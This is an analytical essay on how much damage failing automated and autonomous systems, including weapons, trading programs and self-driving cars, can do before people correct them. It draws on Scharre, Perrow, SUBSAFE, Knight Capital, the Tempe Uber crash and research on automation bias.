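2. In a complex system, these small failures can combine in unexpected ways, even between parts that seem to have nothing to do with each other. There are too many combinations for anyone to list.
3. When an unforeseen combination occurs, the operators often cannot work out what is happening.
4. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next so quickly that the operators have little time to find out or improvise.
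5. Therefore, if people use a complex, tightly coupled system for long enough, they will eventually have an accident that nobody foresaw and nobody could stop in time.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second rests partly on arithmetic. A machine with 1,000 parts has about 166 million possible sets of three. An engineer who spent one second on each set would need more than five years, even without considering the weather or the order in which the parts failed. Three Mile Island is the standard example of the third and fourth steps.

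Perrow accepted that people could make such systems safer, but thought that some would still not be safe enough. He thought society would have to live with the risk of those systems, shut them down or redesign them radically.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Scharre's claim that accidents in complex systems are inevitable can be read trivially to mean that any constant probability of failure above zero eventually leads to a failure. This is true even of a toaster, so it doesn't depend on complexity or tight coupling. It also doesn't indicate when an accident will happen, since a failure that occurs once in a billion years on average is inevitable in this sense.

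The claim that any possible accident will eventually happen can also be false if people keep improving the system. Suppose the chance of an accident is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that an accident ever happens is then about 2%.

Perrow's more substantial claim is that complex, tightly coupled systems can fail in ways that nobody can list beforehand. If so, engineers who add up the probabilities of the failures they have listed will underestimate the total probability of failure by an unknown amount. For example, if the listed failures add up to 1 in 1,000,000 and the unlisted ones to 1 in 10,000, the estimate is about 100 times too low.

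Trials and operating records are valuable because they count failures from any cause, including causes nobody has thought of. After 30,000 representative trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that failures from all causes occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 trials. They need more trials to establish a lower rate, however carefully they study the design.

The accidents that Scharre cites give mixed support to the substantial claim. One is Challenger, but engineers knew about the eroding seals and argued against launching in the cold the night before. Another is the 2011 meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a tsunami more than 40 feet high came over a 30-foot wall and flooded 12 of the plant's 13 backup generators. A wave higher than the wall is easy to imagine, so the mistake was mainly in estimating its likelihood. Exercises had already revealed the weakness of the Patriot's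 identification equipment before a Patriot shot down the Tornado. In all three cases, at least part of what led to the disaster was foreseeable, and a more cautious organisation might have prevented it.

The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's argument better, at least as Scharre describes it in *Army of None* (2018). It took a false track, a misunderstood firing mode and an interceptor that found a different target, and it is hard to imagine anyone listing that sequence in advance. Scharre adds that the two Patriot shootdowns had different causes, as one would expect of a system with many hidden ways to fail. Hindsight can also mislead investigators. After an accident they look for the one warning that mattered, but beforehand it may have been among thousands of warnings that led to nothing.

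### Submarines and high-reliability organisations

Some organisations run dangerous, complicated systems with very few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts were among the researchers who studied them in the 1980s and 1990s and named them high-reliability organisations, according to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). US air traffic control and the flight decks of US aircraft carriers are well-known examples. These organisations train people thoroughly, expect things to go wrong, and learn from near misses. *Machine Failing* (2024) notes that they also let authority move between senior staff and people on the spot as the situation demands.

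The US Navy's submarine force has perhaps the most impressive record. On 10 April 1963 the USS *Thresher* sank during a deep-diving test off New England with 129 people on board. Two months later the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent such accidents. Inspectors check every component that is critical to keeping water out or to bringing a flooded submarine back to the surface, and check it again after each repair. The Navy keeps the records for the submarine's whole life. If anything fails to meet its technical specification, someone must correct it or get the proper authority's approval before the submarine sails.

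The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, according to NAVSEA (2025), the command that runs the programme. The only submarine it has lost since 1963, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, was not certified, and NAVSEA lists the cause as unknown.

At the old rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about 20 submarines in the 62 years to 2025. The chance of losing none would have been far below one in a million, so the rate must have fallen. SUBSAFE probably accounts for much of the drop, though submarines also improved in other ways. Under the failure-free rule, however, 62 years without a loss are still compatible with a true rate of up to one loss every 21 years.

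Perrow's normal accident theory does not specify how often accidents happen, so *Army of None* goes too far when it comments that, under the theory, a record like SUBSAFE's should not be possible. But the record does count against a pessimistic reading of Perrow. The Navy concentrated on flooding, which many different failures can cause, and made it very rare without needing a list of every way to lose a submarine.

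Scharre doubts that this success would carry over to fully autonomous weapons. High-reliability organisations learn largely from routine operations, while a weapon has to work in war against an enemy trying to make it fail. These organisations also depend on skilled people who notice trouble and step in, and a fully autonomous weapon has nobody present to do so.

Parts of SUBSAFE could still be useful. An army could inspect its weapons, keep records on each one throughout its life and refuse to send out any with an unresolved fault. These checks happen before a mission, so they don't require a person on board. They work best when a specification settles whether a part is good, as it usually does for a valve in a submarine's hull. A specification for recognising enemy vehicles can leave out the case that matters, as the Patriot's did. *Machine Failing* argues that normal accident theory and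 the work on high-reliability organisations are too narrow for military systems that rely heavily on software. It also examines flaws in how armed forces buy and develop these systems.

The Navy has applied lessons from submarines and carrier decks to Aegis, the computer system that controls the weapons on many of its warships. Officers write rules for when Aegis may fire months before a deployment, and test how the rules interact. The Navy needed thirty years to understand Aegis with crews supervising it. In *Army of None*, Scharre asked Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Aegis training centre, about running the system unsupervised. Galluch said the Navy would have to "build a little, test a little". Even then, he expected an early disaster like that of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

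## Consequence as the damage possible before correction

After the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, its crew could hold their fire. If an unsupervised Aegis system had made the same mistake, nobody would have been ready to stop it from firing at the next airliner. The harm from a failure depends on what errors the machine can make and how long they can continue before someone corrects them.

Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the amount of damage a failing system could do before its operator could correct it. This depends on both the system's inherent hazard, which is the harm it can cause by performing its task wrongly, and the operator's ability to correct the failure.

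Scharre says a weapon's damage potential depends on its inherent hazard, the time between failure and correction, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition on board and the weapon's geographic reach. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a much higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if nobody can stop either. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also treat payload, range and duration as sources of hazard. They add that people controlling a weapon from hundreds or thousands of miles away tend to know less about what is happening around it.

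### A simple model of damage

Scharre does not combine these factors in a formula. The following model is this reference's own:

*D* = *h* × min(*N*, *r* × *T*)

*D* is the damage, *h* is the harm from each wrong act, *N* is the number of acts available to the machine, *r* is the rate at which it acts, and *T* is the correction time. "Min" means the smaller of the two quantities in brackets. For a weapon, *N* is usually the number of rounds it carries, but it may be lower if only a few things are within reach.

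Suppose a weapon carries eight rounds and, once it starts to fail, fires one by mistake every two minutes. If its operator stops it after ten minutes, it has fired five wrong shots. If nobody stops it for an hour, it has time for 30 but runs out after eight. If every shot needs approval, and the operator sees that the first was a mistake, the weapon fires only one.

This weapon is empty after 16 minutes, so cutting the correction time from an hour to 20 minutes would not reduce the damage. Loading four rounds instead of eight would halve the worst case, no matter how slowly the operator reacted. A program that trades shares, however, can keep placing orders all day. It has practically no limit on *N*, so every minute of delay adds to the damage.

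The figure of one wrong shot depends on the operator noticing the mistake. If the operator refused the first shot, the figure would be zero, but an operator who trusted the machine as much as the Patriot crews did might approve a second and a third.

### Four weapons that attack radars

Scharre's main example compares four weapons that could all use the same sensor and targeting software. Two are existing weapons, the HARM and the Harpy, and two are hypothetical drones that would search for radars, fire missiles at them and fly home. Suppose the software in all four begins to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

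| Weapon | Human control | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit before anyone can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | Semi-autonomous | About 4.5 minutes | 1 |
| Harpy loitering munition | Fully autonomous | More than 2.5 hours | 1 |
| Radar-hunting drone that asks for approval | Semi-autonomous | Hours, but each missile flies for only minutes | 1 |
| Radar-hunting drone that attacks on its own | Fully autonomous | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles allow |

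A HARM can strike the wrong object only if that object comes within its sensor's narrow view during the missile's few minutes of flight. The crew that fired it can then decline to fire any more. The semi-autonomous drone would search a wide area, but it would radio details of each target, perhaps with a picture, to a controller and wait for approval. If one of its missiles went astray, the controller could refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone might roam for thousands of miles and keep attacking until it had no missiles left.

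The example of the two drones best supports Scharre's argument. They could have the same airframe, missiles and faulty software, and differ only in whether a person approves each attack. If each carried six missiles, the autonomous drone could hit six wrong targets, while the one needing approval would probably hit one at most.

The Harpy is a weaker example. Scharre says it has a greater damage potential than the HARM because it has more time and space to find a wrong target. But a Harpy destroys itself when it attacks, so, like a HARM, it can hit only one wrong target. If their warheads are the same size, as Scharre assumes, both can do the same maximum harm to a given target.

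The Harpy's longer search mainly makes a wrong attack more likely. Suppose that an object the software would mistake for an enemy radar comes into view at random, on average once every ten hours. A HARM would have less than a 1% chance of meeting one during its flight, and a Harpy would have about a 22% chance. The example therefore blurs probability and consequence, and raising both because of the Harpy's long flight would count the same two and a half hours twice. If failure means unintended behaviour, the long flight belongs under probability, because a Harpy that never meets such an object has done only what its crew intended.

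When a crew launches several Harpies, a long flight can increase the harm. If ten are in the air when the first one hits a friendly radar, the crew may have no way to recall the other nine.

### Worst case and expected damage

The damage a system "could do" sounds like the worst case, which Scharre often has in mind, as with the drone that empties its magazine. The average damage may be much lower. Suppose the operator of the eight-round weapon stops it after ten minutes in nine failures out of ten, and after an hour in the tenth. The worst case is eight wrong shots, and the average is 5.3. If only a quarter of those shots hit anything that matters, the average is about 1.3 such hits per failure.

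An army planning a long campaign with many autonomous weapons would want to know the average damage, because good and bad luck would roughly even out. A commander deciding whether to place a single weapon next to a hospital would care more about the worst case.

Worst cases are hard to defend because people can always imagine a worse one. One wrong shot might hit an empty field, a fuel depot or a train full of refugees. The physical limits in Scharre's list are easier to defend because an engineer can check how many rounds a weapon carries and how far it can fly. The average damage can't be calculated for a new weapon because nobody knows how often each outcome occurs.

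### Harm after the machine has stopped

Scharre counts the damage until the operator corrects the system or it "ceases operation". At Three Mile Island in 1979, the reactor core partly melted even though control rods had stopped the nuclear reaction early in the accident. The core was still hot and wasn't getting the constant flow of water it needed. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion. The three reactors running at Fukushima in 2011 also shut themselves down correctly after the earthquake, but melted later.

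The reactor can reasonably be considered to include its cooling system, which had not finished its work when the nuclear reaction stopped. In other cases, though, harm clearly appears after the correction. When a faulty thermostat lets a house freeze, ice may split a pipe without spilling much water. The ceiling comes down after the owner gets the heating going again and the ice melts. It makes sense to include all the harm that results from a failure, even if some of it appears after the correction, but then the correction time no longer puts a firm limit on the damage.

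A weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits John Borrie, a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, with comparing an armed machine that has stopped obeying orders to a "mad guard dog". The machine may attack nobody, but friendly troops have to keep away from it. This damage would be zero in the model, which counts only wrong shots.

### Harm from failing to act

Read literally, "the potential damage the autonomous system could do" leaves out failures in which the system does no damage itself but fails to prevent it. When a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire, the fire does the damage. The backup generators at Fukushima did not hurt anyone either, but after the tsunami flooded them, there was no power to pump water through the reactors.

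Scharre's definition of inherent hazard handles failures to act better than the definition of damage potential does. An alarm that fails to sound performs its task incorrectly, and the consequence is that people do not wake up. The definition of damage potential could be corrected in the same way, by defining damage as the difference between what happens and what would have happened if the system had behaved as its operator intended.

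Suppose a gun defends a base against 20 incoming rockets arriving 30 seconds apart. If the gun stops responding for the first five minutes, ten rockets get through. The model still gives the right answer, but *N* and *r* now refer to the enemy's rockets instead of the gun's ammunition. A nearly empty gun could therefore have a very high damage potential.

Omissions also make correction harder. Switching off a gun that is shooting at friendly aircraft leaves the base undefended if a missile attack is under way. Scharre acknowledges in a note that a weapon that loses contact with its operators may sometimes put friendly forces at less risk overall by continuing to fire than by halting. Someone assessing an air-defence weapon needs to estimate both the harm if it fires wrongly and the harm if it fails to fire, and a change that reduces one may increase the other.

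The damage from a failure should be compared with what happens when the system works, not with having no system. A house without a smoke alarm might burn down as badly as one whose alarm failed, but its owner would know there was no alarm and might take more care with candles. Scharre separately discusses the risk of not using autonomous weapons. More than 30 countries have air, rocket or missile defences that can fire under human supervision without waiting for approval, because a large attack could come too fast for people to approve each shot. A country without such defences might suffer greatly, but its losses would result from a decision rather than a machine's failure.

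### Chain reactions and the 2010 flash crash

The model also assumes that each wrong act does a fixed amount of harm. This assumption fails when other people or machines respond.

On 6 May 2010, at 2.32 p.m., a large investor's program began selling 75,000 E-minis, contracts whose value depends on the S&P 500 share index. Markets had been falling all day. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the investor had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Any burst of trading by other programs would therefore make it sell faster. Scharre notes that a sale like this would normally have taken several hours. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45.

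The Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. At 28 seconds past 2.45, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange automatically halted E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover almost at once. Some individual shares still traded at extreme prices. Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2.46 to one cent at 2.49, and was back at $39.51 a minute later. CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the two US regulators, counted more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from the shares' values moments earlier. The main indices nevertheless ended the day only about 3% down.

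The selling program followed its settings. It failed only by the standard of intent, since the investor presumably did not want to sell into a collapsing market. On a calm day, the same settings might have done little harm. How much damage the program could do depended on what everyone else's programs were doing, and its owner could not inspect those programs.

The regulators' staff blamed the combination of the large sale and the unsettled market. US prosecutors also blamed "spoofing" by Navinder Sarao, a London trader they charged in 2015, who had allegedly placed large sell orders he never meant to complete. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, tested this explanation using millisecond data on E-mini orders. They found that imbalances among orders priced well away from the market, as Sarao's alleged orders were, had little or no effect on later prices. They thought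 it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, but their simulation showed that a sale like the one the regulators described could have caused it.

They could not settle the question completely, because analysts don't know how the trading programs worked and nobody can rerun the day without the big sale or without Sarao. If some programs were watching for orders like his, he might have contributed after all. Aldrich and colleagues also raise a doubt about why the crash ended. Reports of some share trades had been reaching the market later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the five-second halt, the reports began to be labeled as late, and the recovery began. The halt may have ended the crash, or the labels may have helped by showing traders which prices were out of date.

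According to Aldrich and colleagues, any of the millions of market actions that day might have set off the collapse. If so, blaming the whole crash on whichever action came first would give almost every trading program the same enormous damage potential, which would not help a regulator decide which programs to restrict. It is more useful to treat the market as one system and look for ways to interrupt a chain reaction once it has started. Exchanges do this with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of these halts took effect.

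No authority above armies can halt a war the way an exchange can halt trading. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker, because the need for approval keeps one wrong engagement from leading automatically to the next. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that a malfunction could start a chain of unintended engagements. But approval by one side's officers cannot control how the other side responds. If a patrol drone sank a warship during a crisis, the direct damage would be one ship and its crew, but the total might include a war. Nobody can reliably estimate that total, because it depends on what foreign leaders decide. An assessment should therefore give a figure for the direct damage and separately describe the situations in which retaliation is likely.

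### Damage with no common unit

The Three Mile Island accident cost $1 billion to clean up and killed nobody. The Patriot missile that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18 killed him and destroyed an aircraft worth far less than $1 billion. Which accident was worse depends on whether damage is measured in money or deaths.

Besides deaths and financial losses, the harms Blanchard and colleagues consider include damage to infrastructure such as power plants, to the natural environment, to data, and to legal principles such as the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. They also note that the same attack can hurt some people, such as those who depend on medical devices that need electricity, more than others.

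Keeping separate totals for deaths, money and the danger of escalation avoids the false precision of putting a price on each kind of damage and adding them all up. That sum would depend on the prices, and people disagree most about the ones that matter most, such as the value of a life or of a ceasefire. An army can rank two weapons without any prices if one has a higher total under every heading. But if one is likely to kill more soldiers and the other more civilians, someone has to make a moral judgement rather than rely on a formula for damage potential.

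### One flaw in a whole fleet

The figures so far are for a single failing system, or for a few launched together. Identical machines usually share software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Scharre therefore asks militaries to consider the total damage that all autonomous weapons of the same type in operation at one time could do. Fifty of the eight-round weapons could fire 400 wrong shots between them, or 250 if somebody stopped them all after ten minutes.

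In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a flaw or are exposed to the same event. The systems need not be identical. At Fukushima, one earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded its backup generators. Machines that share a flaw may not all fail at once, because each fails only when it meets the conditions that trigger the flaw.

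Scharre argues that human mistakes spread less because people vary. A thousand soldiers in the same confusing situation will probably not all misread it in exactly the same way, and someone will hesitate or ask a question on the radio. Scharre thinks the circumstances behind the F/A-18 shootdown were rare and probably would not have recurred, but that those behind the Tornado shootdown could easily have done so. Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Without people to halt them, Patriots in Iraq could have shot down many more friendly aircraft.

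The variety among human operators has limits. Patriot crews had similar training and habitually trusted the machine, and an entire army can act on the same wrong map. Still, one sceptical officer may question what the others trust, while copies of a program given the same input will normally make the same error.

Waymo's driverless taxis had such a flaw in 2026. On 19 April, five of them drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and on 18 May seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, estimates that all 3,871 recalled vehicles had the defect. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Seven human drivers would be unlikely to make the same mistake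 at one set of closed lanes on the same day.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after each group of incidents, and by 29 June it had installed new software in every driverless vehicle. The software did not prevent eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo then changed the limits on where its taxis could go to keep them away from freeway closures, but three more drove through coned-off lanes three days later (Infobae, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU*, 2026).

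On 11 November, California barred the taxis from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. A state spokesperson called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and their vehicles were in the construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). None of the 11 incidents that autumn had caused a collision or an injury, so the state was judging the taxis by the harm they could have caused. That judgment and Waymo's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers can both be correct, because the figure is an average, and a fleet with an excellent average can still share a flaw that might one day kill several road workers.

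Waymo's withdrawal from the freeways removed the danger from the whole fleet at once, without repairs to any car. The company recalled 4,488 vehicles, and at the end of November it still had no final fix for the closed-lane problem. Staying off the freeways also makes some journeys longer and more expensive, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

When machines share software, a company can correct thousands of them at once, but a bad correction also reaches all of them. The regulator is investigating whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its taxis from driving past school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

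Waymo could withdraw its taxis because it owns them all and can reach them by radio. An army that discovered a similar flaw in its drones could ground those still at base, but any out of contact would carry on until they ran out of missiles or fuel.

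## How long correction takes

Even when operators can reach a failing machine, they need time to stop it. Scharre gives two reasons for the delay. Signals may travel slowly between machine and operator, and people need time to realise that something is wrong and choose a remedy. The second reason covers several tasks that can go wrong separately, so it helps to divide the correction time into five stages:

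*T* = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + taking effect

Suppose a thermostat's battery dies on a winter night. Its owner wakes up cold, finds the dead battery, decides to replace it herself instead of calling an engineer, puts in a new one and waits for the radiators to warm up. The correction time starts when the heating stops, which may be hours before she wakes. If the new battery makes no difference, she has to go back to the second stage and look for another cause.

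A correction prevents a given harm only if all five stages together take less time than the harm takes to occur, so a fast reaction does not help someone who notices the problem too late.

### Noticing: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a supervisor in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a timeline.

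| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The supervisor looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switches several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". |
| 3.9 | The car comes out of a curve, 243 feet from the point of impact. |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision but holds off braking for one second. |
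| About 1 | The supervisor looks up. |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down gradually. |
| 0.02 | The supervisor starts to steer left. |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph. |

The supervisor braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their supervisors had sometimes encountered people doing so.

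Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The supervisor was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car did not alert her when the hold began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit, the software did not brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking to avoid possible interference between the radars.

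According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to react. The supervisor was streaming a television show. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds straight on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road. When she looked up, she had about a second left before impact. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph, so even full braking at that instant, with no reaction time, would have been slightly too late to avoid the woman, but it would have cut the impact speed to under 20 mph.

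The investigators named the supervisor's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor oversight as a contributing one. About five months before the crash, the company had gone from two people in each car to one. Cameras recorded the supervisors, but managers rarely looked at the video. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that immediately alerts the supervisor after they look away for several seconds. This shortens the noticing stage.

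### Understanding: Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island knew almost immediately that they had an emergency, but they took more than two hours to find the cause.

Scharre, following Perrow, traces the accident to a leaky seal. Moisture from the seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two pumps that supplied cooling water. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, so their water could not get through. A repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown the valve was closed. The reactor shut itself down, the pressure inside it rose, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The relief valve then stuck open and let the reactor's cooling water escape. All this happened within 13 seconds.

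The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the stuck one after two hours and 20 minutes. The control room had about 2,000 alarms, and some instruments were misleading. Scharre writes that the relief valve's indicator light had failed, but the presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the light showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed.

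The operators decided and acted quickly, but they also made the fault worse because they misunderstood it. Another instrument suggested that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply while water was still escaping through the stuck valve.

The Kemeny commission concluded that the eight-minute delay added to the confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The longer delay let enough water escape to uncover the core. A correction time therefore means little without an estimate of how fast the damage is growing, and the operators could not make that estimate because they did not know they were losing water.

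By the time the operators blocked the leak, the core was badly damaged, and steam and gas were obstructing the flow of water. They restored steady cooling only that evening, almost 16 hours after the first pumps stopped, so most of the correction time came after they had found the stuck valve.

People can be slow to understand a fault even when they can feel it. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in 1970, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the engineers on the ground took 17 minutes to find the source of the strange readings that followed.

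### Deciding: Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through 45 minutes of unwanted trading. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, explains how it happened.

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and send those to stock exchanges. Power Peg, an old function in the program, originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003. In 2005 it moved the counting to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked after the change.

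In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag, or software switch, that had once turned on Power Peg. Reusing it would have been harmless if Knight had removed Power Peg from all eight servers, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

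When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it had no count to stop it. From 212 parent orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks, almost 1,500 a second on average. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have.

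From 8.01 that morning, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Trading did not open until 9.30, so staff had almost an hour and a half to fix the problem before it cost anything. But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions when the market opened. The positions were in an account that collected trades from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

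At this point Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market without knowing what was wrong with it. That would have interrupted its customers' legitimate orders, but waiting cost about $10 million a minute on average. Knight had no procedure for this choice. Its technology team tried to diagnose the fault while the program kept trading.

In one attempt at a fix, the team suspected the new code and made matters worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so new orders carrying the flag now triggered it there too. An operator may be able to stop a machine knowing only that it is doing harm, but has to understand the machine to repair it while it runs. Knight's staff chose to attempt a repair before they understood the fault.

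An automatic limit would have been much faster than any of them. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were collecting, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. At the average rate they grew that morning, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. According to the SEC (2013), Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the agency's charges, in the first case brought under a 2010 rule on controlling the risks of market access.

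### Acting: Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

Sometimes an operator knows what to do but cannot do it. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with a faulty sensor that made the aircraft seem to be pointing too steeply upwards. In response, an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly tilted the tail's stabiliser to push the nose down.

The preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, published that April, shows that the pilots took the recommended step of cutting electric power to the stabiliser within about a minute of the first push. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a dangerous position, and the pilots had to move it back by turning a wheel by hand. The first officer reported that this did not work, probably because the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of air on the tail made the wheel too stiff to turn. The pilots apparently switched the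 power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

The off switch worked but did not undo what the machine had already done. An operator's ability to take corrective action should therefore include returning the system to a safe state, which may take more strength, time or equipment than switching it off.

Under better conditions, people can correct a weapon within seconds. During the 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, an officer in an American F-15E was steering a bomb by remote control towards a supposed Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the bomb's camera became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. Scharre uses the incident to show how people can act as fail-safes. The officer had large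 advantages over the supervisor in Tempe, because he was already watching the target and had his hands on the controls.

### How quickly drivers take over

Many experiments have measured how quickly people can take over from a self-driving car. Typically, volunteers sit in a driving simulator while the car drives itself. An alarm then signals them to take control, often because of an obstacle ahead, and researchers time how long they take to steer, brake or press a button.

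Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (2019). The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was about 2.7 seconds, with condition averages ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing another task that required them to look away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when the alarm used sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment. Takeover times varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages.

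The variation matters for safety because the slowest drivers are the most likely to crash. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took over when there was no emergency, taking between about 2 and almost 26 seconds. A car that always allowed ten seconds would give most of these drivers enough time, but not all of them.

Drivers also need time to regain good control after they first touch the controls. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers in a simulator needed up to about 40 seconds after automation disengaged to steer steadily again. In terms of the five stages, most takeover times measure how long people take to start acting, but not how long the action takes to have its full effect.

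These experiments probably make takeovers look easier than they are in real life. Most of them use an alarm, so the driver doesn't have to notice the problem unaided. Volunteers also know that researchers are watching them and that something is likely to happen. In Tempe, the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, after the supervisor had looked up.

Trent Victor and colleagues tested what happens without an alarm in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, drivers supervised a car that steered and kept its distance very reliably for about 30 minutes, then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had told them about the car's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle. They had seen it, but many had expected the car to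 deal with it. A camera that tracks where a driver is looking would not have detected this mistake, because it measures only the first stage of correction.

### Automation bias and reliable machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking it against other evidence. It can lead people to miss a problem because the machine did not report it, or to follow a wrong recommendation. The Patriot crews' trust in their computer is one example.

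In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation, with or without a computer that was supposed to alert them to events. Both groups could see the gauges, but when the computer missed an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

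The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why such problems are hard to avoid. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to supervise the machine and take over when it fails. The supervisor's skills decline from lack of practice, yet the situations that require them to take over are likely to be the hardest. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training its operators.

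Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, calls a similar problem the "automation conundrum". In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), she argues that as automation becomes more capable and reliable, the people overseeing it become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over. The NTSB reached the same view after the Tempe crash, describing the supervisor's long distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency". The supervisor's case is not the clearest evidence for this view, because she was watching television against company rules, which somebody might do during any dull job.

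Experiments give better evidence and show some limits to the effect. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a simulator while also supervising an automatic system. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. But volunteers who only supervised the system detected its failures well. Competition from other tasks was therefore an important part of the problem, and employers can reduce it by giving supervisors fewer other tasks.

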